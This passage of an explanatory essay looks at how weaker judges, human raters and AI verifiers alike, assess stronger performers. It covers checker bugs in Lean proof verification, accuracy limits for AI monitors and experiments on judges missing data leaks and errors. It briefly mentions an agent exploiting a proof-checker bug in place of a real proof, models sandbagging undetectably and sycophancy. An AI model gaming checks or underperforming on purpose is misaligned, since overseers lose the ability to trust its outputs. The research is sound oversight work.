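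Shared leniency was a larger problem in a task that required much more inference. In *Applying the DSM-5 Alternative Model of Personality Disorders* (Garner, Blocher and colleagues, 2022), 17 doctoral students in psychology read a book about a woman known as Madeline G. and rated her personality. The students agreed well with one another (intraclass correlation 0.73), but their averaged ratings agreed less well with an expert's (0.58). The expert rated 12 traits as clinically significant and the students rated 6, missing callousness, deceitfulness and manipulativeness, among others.

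More students would not have closed this gap, because they largely shared the error. Garner and colleagues suggest that the students may have been uncomfortable giving high clinical scores, which could explain part of the gap. On a second instrument, the raters sorted 200 statements by how well they described the woman, without choosing a clinical level directly, and the students' combined result agreed with the expert's at 0.78. The study also covered only one patient and one expert, who had co-edited the book and could have been wrong.

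### Why experts can lose marks on a checklist

Giving raters a list of actions to tick can reduce how much they have to infer. Medical schools do this in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates interview and examine actors playing patients. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) found that experienced doctors scored lower than trainees on such checklists but received higher overall ratings from examiners.

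Experts skip steps because they need fewer to reach a decision, as Chumley explains in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?* (2008). Once a doctor has enough information for a diagnosis, further questions may add nothing, but the doctor still loses a mark for each one left out. Checklists also don't record why a student asks a question. Chumley describes two students who both ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said suggested migraine, and the other asks every patient the same questions. They earn the same marks, although a doctor watching them could see that the first student's reasoning is more advanced.

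Replacing the checklist with a better count is hard. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues classified everything that 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians said in simulated interviews. Questions made up 76% of the students' remarks and 67% of the family physicians'. The family physicians spent more of the interview on things like expressing sympathy, giving information and summarizing. Only the pattern of summaries differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the signs of expertise were too subtle to count.

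Later evidence suggests that the problem is less general than the 1999 title implies. Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that the claim rests mainly on two psychiatry stations. They compared checklists with rating scales at 27 stations for doctors in their first to fourth years of specialist training. Both kinds of score rose equally with training at 13 stations, and only one station had a rise in rating-scale scores but not in checklist scores. However, these doctors were all still in training, and the habit of skipping steps may develop later.

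The choice of checklist items matters too. *Development and validation of clinical performance assessment in simulated medical emergencies* reports that 11 experts completed most items more often than 7 less experienced clinicians. 64% of the experts asked about medications, and none of the novices did. But only 45% of the experts took the patient's temperature, against 71% of the novices, and the researchers dropped that item. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, tested checklists of items that help a doctor choose between competing diagnoses. Earlier research had found that scores on such checklists generalised better than scores on checklists that reward thoroughness.

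An AI judge with a checklist, like the one in Zhu's experiment, could make the same mistake when a correct answer takes fewer steps than the checklist's writers expected.

### Crowds rating surgeons

Several research teams have paid members of the public to score videos of operations. Most used general scales that cover qualities such as depth perception, efficiency and the use of both hands. *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill* (White, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 49 surgeons doing two practice exercises in a laboratory. *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills* (Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) used videos of 12 surgeons with widely varying experience repairing bladders in live pigs. Its crowd workers earned 75 cents per survey and completed all their ratings in under five hours, while seven expert surgeons took 14 days.

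Two other teams used real operations by qualified surgeons. Ghani, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring to Improve*, studied 12 practising surgeons removing prostates with a surgical robot. Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, studied eight keyhole operations to remove part of the oesophagus, which is a much more complex procedure. They cut each video into eight clips.

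| Study | Performers | Agreement between crowd and surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | 49 surgeons, practice exercises | 0.84 and 0.92 (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency) |
| Holst and colleagues | 12 surgeons of varied experience, pigs | 0.95 (correlation) |
| Ghani and colleagues | 12 practising surgeons, patients | 0.78 (correlation) |
| Ketel and colleagues | Consultant surgeons, patients | 0.18 per clip, 0.42 per operation (intraclass correlation) |

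Agreement was lower in the studies of qualified surgeons, but the operations were also more complex and the measures differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of skill.

The crowds' ratings also covered a much narrower range than the surgeons' ratings. In the prostate study, surgeons' average scores ranged from 15.8 to 21.7 when other surgeons rated them and from 19.2 to 20.9 when the crowd did. Ghani explained in Urology Times' *Evaluating web videos found feasible for RARP peer review* (2016) that crowd workers tend to avoid extreme scores, while experts are more confident about using them. Averaging more ratings can also narrow the range, because individual errors cancel out. Each clip score in the oesophagus study averaged ratings from more than 30 crowd workers but only two experts.

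Crowds were most useful for finding the weakest performers. In the prostate study, the crowd and the surgeon raters consistently agreed on the order of the lower-scoring surgeons, and Ghani and a colleague suggested using crowds for a first pass, much like the first judge in an AI cascade. The oesophagus study offers less support because the two groups agreed only on which of the eight operations was worst, and they had a one-in-eight chance of doing so by luck.

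### Can people recognise skill greater than their own?

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who lack a skill often also lack the knowledge needed to judge it. Their theory predicts that laypeople will struggle most to judge the best performers. Their most famous result is about self-assessment, with students in the bottom quarter on tests of grammar, logic and humour tending to rank themselves above the 60th percentile (Ehrlinger et al., 2008).

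Kruger and Dunning also asked students from the bottom and top quarters of the grammar test to grade tests by five of their peers, and the weaker students graded less accurately. Dunning's later review of this research, *On Identifying Human Capital*, concludes that most people fail to recognise genius and superior ideas, and that organisations have trouble identifying their best experts. Dunning calls this the predicament of the flawed evaluator.

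Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 70 of 100 questions and marks every exam against their own answers. A perfect exam would score 70, because the judge would mark 30 correct answers wrong. An exam that gave the same answers as the judge, including the 30 wrong ones, would score 100. The judge could still give very weak exams low scores, since most of their answers would differ from the judge's correct ones.

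Critics have mainly attacked the self-assessment result. An article in Scientific American points out that people in the bottom quarter outscore only 12.5% of their peers on average, so if they guess 62%, they overestimate by 49.5 points. People in the top quarter outscore 87.5% on average, so the same guess would be 25.5 points too low. The famous pattern, in which low scorers overestimate their rank and high scorers underestimate it, would therefore appear even if everyone made the same guess and knew nothing about their own rank.

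*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* also objects that researchers subtract a person's actual score from their self-estimate and then compare the difference with the actual score, so the same number appears on both sides. If the self-estimates were random and varied as much as the scores, the difference and the score would still have a correlation of about −0.71. Low scorers would seem overconfident even if the data contained no psychological effect.

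Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is the Dunning-Kruger Effect real?*, consider whether unskilled people are more rational than they appear. People with little evidence about their own ability can reasonably guess that they are near average, and that guess will be too high if they are unskilled. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite similar results among medical students and laboratory technicians, but repeating the comparison in new groups does not answer the statistical objections.

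The peer-grading result avoids these problems because the measure of graders' accuracy does not use their own scores. However, it shows only that weak students judge less well in general. The stronger claim about genius would need evidence that weak students' accuracy falls as the work gets better. The link between doing a task well and judging it well also varies by task, and Kim found no reliable link for essays.

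### When a narrow range looks like inability

Agreement can fall among the best performers even if the rater is just as accurate in judging them, because they differ less from one another than performers in general do. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose a rater's scores have a correlation of *r* = 0.8 with true skill across all performers, and the spread of skill among the best is *u* = 0.4 times the full spread. If the relationship is linear and the rater's errors are equally large at every level, the correlation among the best is

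*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.47

The correlation drops because skill varies less among the best performers. If skill and scores each have a variance of 1 in the full group, skill accounts for 0.64 of the variance in scores and error for 0.36. Among the best, the part due to skill shrinks to 0.64 × 0.4², or about 0.10, while the error stays at 0.36 because the rater has not changed. Skill now explains only about 22% of the variance in scores, so the correlation falls to √0.22, or about 0.47.

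A rater who really could not tell excellent work from good work would also give almost no extra points for extra skill among the best performers. The rater in this example gives an average of 0.8 extra points for each extra point of skill, among the best performers as well as the rest. The size of the errors, which López-Ruiz and colleagues reported in scale points, is also worth checking but can mislead on its own. A rater who gave every top performer the group's true average would not be telling them apart at all, yet would typically be wrong by only 0.4 points, less than the 0.6 of the rater in the example.

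Researchers can also test raters on pairs of performers whose skill differs by a fixed amount. If the gap is half the standard deviation of the full group, the rater in the example should pick the better performer about 68% of the time, whether both are weak or both are excellent. A lower success rate when both are excellent would point to a real inability to tell excellent performers apart.

The prostate study may have found lower agreement because its practising surgeons differed less in skill than the mixed group who operated on pigs. If their skill varied about 0.4 times as much, the range-restriction formula would reduce the correlation from 0.95 to roughly the observed 0.78.

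A narrower spread of skill cannot plausibly explain the results for oesophagus surgery. To bring 0.95 down to 0.18, the spread would have to be about 6% of that in the mixed group, but the experts' scores for the clips ran from 7.5 to 19.5 on a scale from 4 to 20. This comparison is rough because 0.18 is an intraclass correlation. The experts' scores also had a correlation of −0.81 with blood loss, against −0.39 for the crowd's, so the experts seem to have seen real differences that the crowd mostly missed. Both correlations with blood loss are very uncertain because they come from only eight operations.

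A narrow range of experience can also hide a relationship between experience and scores. Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, tested a commercial service that trains non-experts to rate surgical videos. Among practising surgeons removing gallbladders, scores correlated at 0.90 with the number of such operations they had done. Among surgeons with fewer than 50 operations, the correlation was only 0.14, but experience cannot vary much within that group. It is more worrying that trainees and practising surgeons had almost the same average score, at 20.21 and 20.25.

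The most direct check is to have experts rate the same performances. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (2023), Olsen, Konge and colleagues showed 149 volunteers and two experienced surgeons videos of 15 surgeons at three skill levels operating on a simulator. The experts' scores separated the novice surgeons from the most experienced ones, while the volunteers' scores did so on only one of three parts of the operation. The comparison somewhat favoured the experts, because the researchers combined the experts' scores across all three parts but analysed the volunteers' scores for each part separately. But when also asked whether they would trust each surgeon to operate on them, the volunteers said yes for 49% of the novice surgeons' videos and 52% of the most experienced surgeons' videos.

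## When checking is easier than producing, and when the evidence is missing

A judge can check some kinds of output with a simple, conclusive test, whereas people who rate surgery or essays must rely mostly on their own impression of the work. Factoring is the standard example. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 works. For a number with hundreds of digits, the search can take enormous computing power, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

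When a model splits a number into two factors, the factors are a certificate, information that lets a judge confirm an answer without repeating the work of finding it. A judge that multiplies correctly never accepts a wrong pair, so its miss rate is zero no matter how much more capable the model is.

Unit tests and answer keys are weaker certificates. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A failed test proves that something is wrong, but a passed test covers only that input. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. An answer key lets a judge mark questions it could not answer itself, but it covers only questions someone has already answered. A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning.

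In *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, Gutiérrez (2026) warns that verification is "not universally easier than generation". False claims are easy to catch when they break a rule of syntax or arithmetic, or contradict a cited source or a formal specification. Catching other false claims takes about as much expertise as producing the right answer.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. One such rule allows a step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". To check that step, a program only has to confirm that the two copies of A match, without interpreting A.

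Writing proofs in this much detail used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. There was no readable paper, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One day later, the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann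 Hypothesis* (2026).

The judges in this case were Lean's kernel, the small program that must approve every proof, and several independent programs that do the same job. Two of these, con-leche and nanoda, checked the proof, though neither could have found it. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), con-leche accepted all 1.47 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, while nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

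Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before they could explain it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still relies on thirteen statements it does not fully prove. A rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and six kernels accepted it too.

A proof without a certificate is much harder to verify. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, also tried to prove the hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. If they had found none, the draft could still have been wrong, because readers can miss an error in 940 pages.

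### Faults in the checker

Kernels can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean users run several checkers in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

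Gutiérrez gives a formula for how much extra judges help. Suppose that all the judges overlook a share *c* of the faults, and that each independently catches a share *s* of the rest. If a flag from any judge is enough to reject the output, the miss rate of *m* judges is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)^*m*

With *c* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8, one judge misses 28% of faults and three together miss 10.7%, but adding more judges can't bring the miss rate below 10%. Lowering that limit requires a different kind of judge or new evidence.

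*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how the developers of con-leche formally proved that its checking method never accepts an inconsistent set of theorems, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not bugs in the compiler or other software that runs it. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' software.

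Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, so models from the same family produced both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This shared origin is a much less serious weakness than it would be if con-leche's verdict were an opinion, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and older checkers such as nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof.

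### What people still had to judge

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. That question is the first of four in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before Alpöge's release. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem and whether it exploits a flaw in the kernel.

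Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People tend to notice a mistake like this because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem applies only to numbers that meet some condition, and a slip makes the condition impossible to meet, the theorem is automatically true and every kernel will accept a trivial proof of it.

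Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis states that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number *s*, then the real part of *s* is ½, unless *s* is a negative even number or 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains the exception for 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to produce about −0.977. The first version of the statement left out this exception, and two mathematicians pointed out the problem. That version would have been false if the arbitrary value had been 0, but because it is not 0, the exception makes no difference.

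The people checking this statement had two advantages. It was short, because Mathlib already defined the zeta function, and it predated the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit their argument.

Other statements are much harder to check. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. A person needs a great deal of expertise to check statements like these, even though running the kernel on a proof requires none.

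People can also misunderstand what a kernel has checked. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

### Work that carries no certificate

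Most outputs that AI judges evaluate have no certificate that a program could check. Nobody has written a complete formal description of what makes an essay persuasive, medical advice sound, a reply harmless, code easy to maintain or an agent's plan good for its user. Even in mathematics, the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested had neither an answer key nor a formal proof, so they had to rely on their own ability.

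For some tasks, there can be easily checked proof that an output is bad but not that it is good. If an input makes a program reveal a password, the program is insecure, and even a weak judge can confirm this by running the program on that input. A long search that finds no such input does not prove that the program is secure. A judge could be certain that it is secure only if someone had formally proved it, and the proof would depend on a correct definition of "secure".

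### A limit on every judge

A skilled enough judge could do without a certificate in many of these cases, but skill doesn't help if good and bad outputs look the same to the judge.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions. *P* describes what the judge sees when the output is good, and *Q* describes what it sees when the output is bad. TV is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of observations. It is 0 if good and bad outputs look exactly alike to the judge and 1 if they never look alike.

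Suppose that 30% of bad outputs contain a phrase that good outputs never contain, and that the rest look just like good outputs. The chance of not seeing the phrase is 1 for a good output and 0.7 for a bad one, so TV is 0.3.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical result from decision theory to set a limit for any judge of a single output:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

The proof is short. Let *A* be the set of observations that the judge accepts. The judge then accepts a share *P*(*A*) of the good outputs and catches a share 1 − *Q*(*A*) of the bad ones, so

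balanced accuracy = ½ [*P*(*A*) + 1 − *Q*(*A*)] = ½ + ½ [*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)]

By definition, *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) cannot exceed TV, which gives the limit. Random choices do not help, because a randomized judge is a mixture of fixed rules and cannot do better on average than the best of them. A judge reaches the limit by accepting exactly the observations that are more probable under *P* than under *Q*.

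With a TV of 0.3, the ceiling on balanced accuracy is 65%. The best judge in the example flags only outputs with the telltale phrase, so it raises no false alarms but misses 70% of bad outputs. If it also flagged half of the other outputs at random, its miss rate would fall to 35%, but its false alarm rate would rise to 50% and its balanced accuracy would drop to 57.5%.

Making the judge more capable doesn't raise this ceiling, but giving it more information may. For example, reading the prompt as well as the reply helps a judge recognize the "food flavorings" code. Extra information can never lower TV, because the judge can ignore it.

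The formula allows up to 100% accuracy when the output alone determines whether it is good. For example, the text of a proof determines whether it is valid, so no valid proof is identical to an invalid one, and TV is 1. A judge who misses an error in a proof has the evidence needed to find it but lacks the skill or care. TV doesn't measure how hard the judging is. The digits of a number determine whether it has exactly two prime factors, but working this out may take more computing power than any judge has.

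A judge may be unable to assess an output when its quality depends on something the judge cannot see, such as a fact about the world or how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test may give the same answer as one that cannot do better, and a judge that sees only that answer cannot tell which kind of model gave it.

### Judges that overlook available evidence

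Xu built a task with an exactly known TV to test how close AI judges come to the limit. In each session, a customer of a shared AI service asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The judge has to decide whether the assistant leaked another customer's data.

There were 40 kinds of detail, each with four equally plausible values. Xu drew two of the four at random and tossed a coin to decide which was the customer's and which was someone else's. Leaked and genuine values therefore had the same distribution, so TV was 0. In an easier version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as the blood type O+ in place of a delivery address, and TV was 1. Mixing the two versions gave any TV in between.

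Nine models acted as judges, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When TV was 0, they all scored about 50%, the best possible score. When TV was 1, they averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that kind of detail scored 100%.

Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the request. Average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% across the seven models tested with and without the instruction. In the sessions where TV was 0, it stayed at chance (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as it must under the limit. The models could often recognise that a blood type was not an address, but they usually failed to use this in their judgments without the instruction.

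### Imagined and executed second runs

In another experiment, Xu returned to leaks that a judge cannot detect from a single session, this time also showing the judge a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed. If the assistant's answer changed too, it must have depended on data it should not have used. Xu also gave some judges an explicit rule to compare the stated values and block the session if they differed. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

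| What the judge had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (judge told to imagine the second run) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help because the models could not know what it would contain. Their imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four values, because they mostly repeated the value they had already seen. Xu also let them answer that they could not verify a session, which was the only correct response to a single run, but they did so just 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B instead approved 98% of leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean sessions.

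A judge can miss a leak even when it has executed runs to compare. If each run leaks one of four values at random, there is a 4^(1 − *k*) probability that all *k* runs show the same value and the judge sees no difference. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore 87.5% with two runs and 99.2% with four. Models told to compare only the stated value came within a percentage point of both figures.

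The judge also has to know where to look. When the leak could appear in a detail mentioned in passing, judges that compared only the requested value missed 98.6% of those leaks. Judges told to look for any difference missed only 9.6% but raised false alarms on 75.7% of clean sessions, because harmless details also varied between runs.

The method worked less consistently on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses. Judges saw a comparison rule and the same question asked with the opposite view. They averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and the rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%. A developer would therefore need to test each judge on each kind of fault.

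### Three parts of the shortfall

Xu divides a judge's shortfall from 100% into missing evidence, missing knowledge and unused evidence. The division uses a second distance, TV*ₕ*, which counts only the differences that a judge with a given level of knowledge could use. It is never larger than TV. The shortfall is then

1 − balanced accuracy = (½ − ½ TV) + ½ (TV − TV*ₕ*) + (½ + ½ TV*ₕ* − balanced accuracy)

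The three terms on the right are, in order, missing evidence, missing knowledge and unused evidence. Xu's task has an example of each, given here in percentage points and ignoring small sampling differences.

| What the assistant leaked | Missing evidence | Missing knowledge | Unused evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's plausible address | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| An address that the test's design reserved for leaks | 0 | 50 | 0 |
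| A blood type in place of an address | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |

In the middle row, anyone who knew which address was reserved for leaks could catch every leak, but nothing about the address itself shows that it is reserved. The models scored 49.8%, and even the 20-line program scored only 50%, because the address was on its list of valid values. Whether a failure counts as missing knowledge or unused evidence depends on what the judge is supposed to know. Xu reasonably assumes that all nine models know a blood type is not an address, but the two kinds of failure would be harder to separate for a subtle error in a medical report.

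### How far this clears weak judges

Xu's results are the strongest evidence that judges often fail for reasons other than weakness. The same models scored much higher when given better evidence and clear instructions. The size of the shortfall on the blood-type task also had no clear relationship with the models' general capability (rank correlation 0.15). But with only nine models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a moderate advantage for more capable judges could easily have gone unnoticed.

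The instruction about the right kind of value told the judges what to check, which a stronger judge might have worked out from the original prompt. That prompt asked only whether the session was safe to release. The models had little chance to work out more, because Xu limited their replies to 40 tokens (short pieces of text), enough for a verdict but not for much reasoning. Models newer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with room to reason, might have found the right check themselves. Even with the instruction, the judges fell 16.2 points short of a perfect score, and Xu accepts that limited capability may explain some of this.

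The task was also artificial, although Xu found a similar pattern in sessions produced by exploiting a real software bug. Xu had first repaired an earlier version of that benchmark, which had a flaw that two AI judges missed. A weak judge with the right evidence could score 100% because comparing two addresses takes almost no expertise. With a long proof, by contrast, all the evidence is already on the page, but the judge may still lack the skill to find a false step.

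## How error detection changes as the capability gap widens

A written solution to a mathematics problem contains all the evidence a judge needs to find a mistake. Zhou and colleagues used such problems to measure how a judge's errors change as the generator becomes more capable.

### Fifteen models checking one another

The experiment used 15 models, each as both generator and verifier. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems, from school word problems to olympiad questions), college-level knowledge (1,196) and natural-language reasoning (901).

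Zhou and colleagues measured a generator's strength by its pass rate and a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models, so a problem that scores 0.9 is easy and one that scores 0.2 is hard. Each verifier judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, four right and four wrong where the generator had produced enough of both.

A strong generator makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, which alone could make its mistakes look harder to catch. To rule this out, the researchers calculated miss rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and compared one wrong solution from each generator per problem.

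Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model in the main comparison, missed 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Miss rates rose with the generator's strength in all three subjects and for nearly every verifier.

False alarms became slightly rarer at the same time. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct solutions from weak generators and nearly all of those from the strongest. A developer who tracked only false alarms would therefore think the verifier was improving, when it was actually getting closer to accepting every solution. A judge that misses 83% of wrong solutions has a balanced accuracy of at most 58.5%, even if it never raises a false alarm.

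Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but is worse at mathematics. It solved about 40% of problems with a difficulty score between 0.2 and 0.3, while Qwen3-32B solved about 60%. The 83% miss rate therefore occurred without an enormous capability gap.

Some of that 83% may come from blind spots that the two models share, since both belong to the Qwen series. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a parallel study, distinguishes between models checking their own work, the work of related models, and the work of unrelated models. Zhou and colleagues cite its finding that checking works particularly well between unrelated models. But shared blind spots cannot explain the whole pattern, because miss rates also rose for verifiers from other developers.

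Faulty answer keys may also have inflated the figure. When a key is wrong, a strong generator's answer that was marked wrong is often right, and a verifier's accepting it counts as missing an error. A weak generator's answer to the same problem is more likely to be actually wrong. The researchers used several programs and two models to check whether each answer matched the key, but those checks do not reveal mistakes in the key.

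### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

In one of the problems, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2, which has probability 1/36, or if both pick odd primes, which has probability 25/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly and stated that the sum is odd if exactly one person picks 2. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including the one with an odd sum, and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction, rejected the solution and calculated a probability of 13/18.

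GPT-4o missed the case where both people pick 2. Its later steps followed correctly from this mistake and led to the answer 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the solution and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd. Qwen had solved the problem while checking the other solution, so its error looks more like what Xu calls unused evidence than missing knowledge.

To test whether the example was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. It found fewer of these visible slips in stronger generators' solutions. This supports the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is itself an AI judge, so it may have found fewer partly because stronger models' slips were harder to notice.

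A verifier that relies on visible slips can get much worse without changing at all. Suppose it catches 90% of the wrong solutions that contain a slip and 15% of those that don't. If 70% of a weak generator's wrong solutions contain a slip, the verifier misses

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 85% = 32.5%

If only 3% of a strong generator's wrong solutions contain a slip, the verifier misses 82.8% of them. These inputs are invented, but they show how the same verifier could produce miss rates like those in the experiment. Slips are a surface cue, like the bad language that Kim's student teachers noticed while overlooking that the essay lacked a clear point.

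Miss rates still rose with generator strength when the verifier was told to solve the problem before checking the solution, and when a different prompt asked for a step-by-step check. The same was true when the verifier was Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times the size of Qwen2.5-72B, or either of two reasoning models, which write much longer chains of thought before they answer. The reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones, whereas the other verifiers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

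### What a filter leaves behind

A better generator makes fewer mistakes, so a judge can miss a larger share of them without users seeing a higher proportion of wrong answers. Suppose a judge filters 1,000 answers from each of two generators. The weaker generator gets 50% of its answers wrong, and the judge misses 32% of those and rejects 10% of the correct ones. The stronger generator gets 20% wrong, and the judge misses 83% of those and rejects 2% of the correct ones. Wrong answers then make up about 26% of the accepted answers from the weaker generator and 17% of those from the stronger one. The miss rates come from the experiment, and the other input figures are invented.

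| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before filtering | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 160 | 166 |
| Correct answers accepted | 450 | 784 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 26% | 17% |

The stronger generator's accepted answers are more often correct, almost entirely because it made fewer mistakes in the first place. The judge cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 26% for the weaker generator, but only from 20% to 17% for the stronger one. It accepted slightly more wrong answers from the stronger generator (166 against 160), even though that generator made 300 fewer mistakes.

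The judge's contribution is easier to see in odds, the number of wrong answers for each correct one:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

The judge multiplies the odds by 0.32/0.90, or about 0.36, for the weaker generator and by 0.83/0.98, or about 0.85, for the stronger one. A factor of 1 would mean the judge made no difference.

A developer who tested the judge only on the weaker generator would expect the judge's error rates to stay the same after an upgrade to the stronger one, which would make about 8% of the accepted answers wrong. In this example, the actual share is twice that.

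The experiment found the same pattern. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's pass rate was 10.3 percentage points below that of the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference shrank to 2.5 points. Filtering helped weak and medium-strength generators most, because GPT-4o caught many of their mistakes and still accepted most of their correct solutions.

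Asking the same judge again may not help much, because repeated checks cannot catch the mistakes it always misses, as in Gutiérrez's formula. Suppose a judge misses 83% of mistakes on average, and a system accepts an answer only if it passes five checks. If each check independently has an 83% chance of missing any given mistake, about 39% of mistakes pass all five. If the judge instead always misses 80% of mistakes and has a 15% chance per check of missing each of the others, the average miss rate is still 83%, but about 80% of mistakes pass all five.

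*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the share of mistakes a judge nearly always misses grows as generators become stronger, and cites miss rates from Zhou and colleagues as evidence. But those rates are averages, which do not separate the mistakes a judge sometimes misses from those it always misses.

### When a more capable verifier helps

Averaged over all problems, verifiers that solved more problems themselves also judged solutions better. The relationship was nearly linear in mathematics and college-level knowledge, but it depended heavily on problem difficulty.

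The correlation between a verifier's pass rate and its balanced accuracy was strongest on problems of medium difficulty (scores of 0.4 to 0.5), where it exceeded 0.9. Even there, a higher pass rate could improve balanced accuracy only modestly. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a verifier that solved about half of them reached about 70%.

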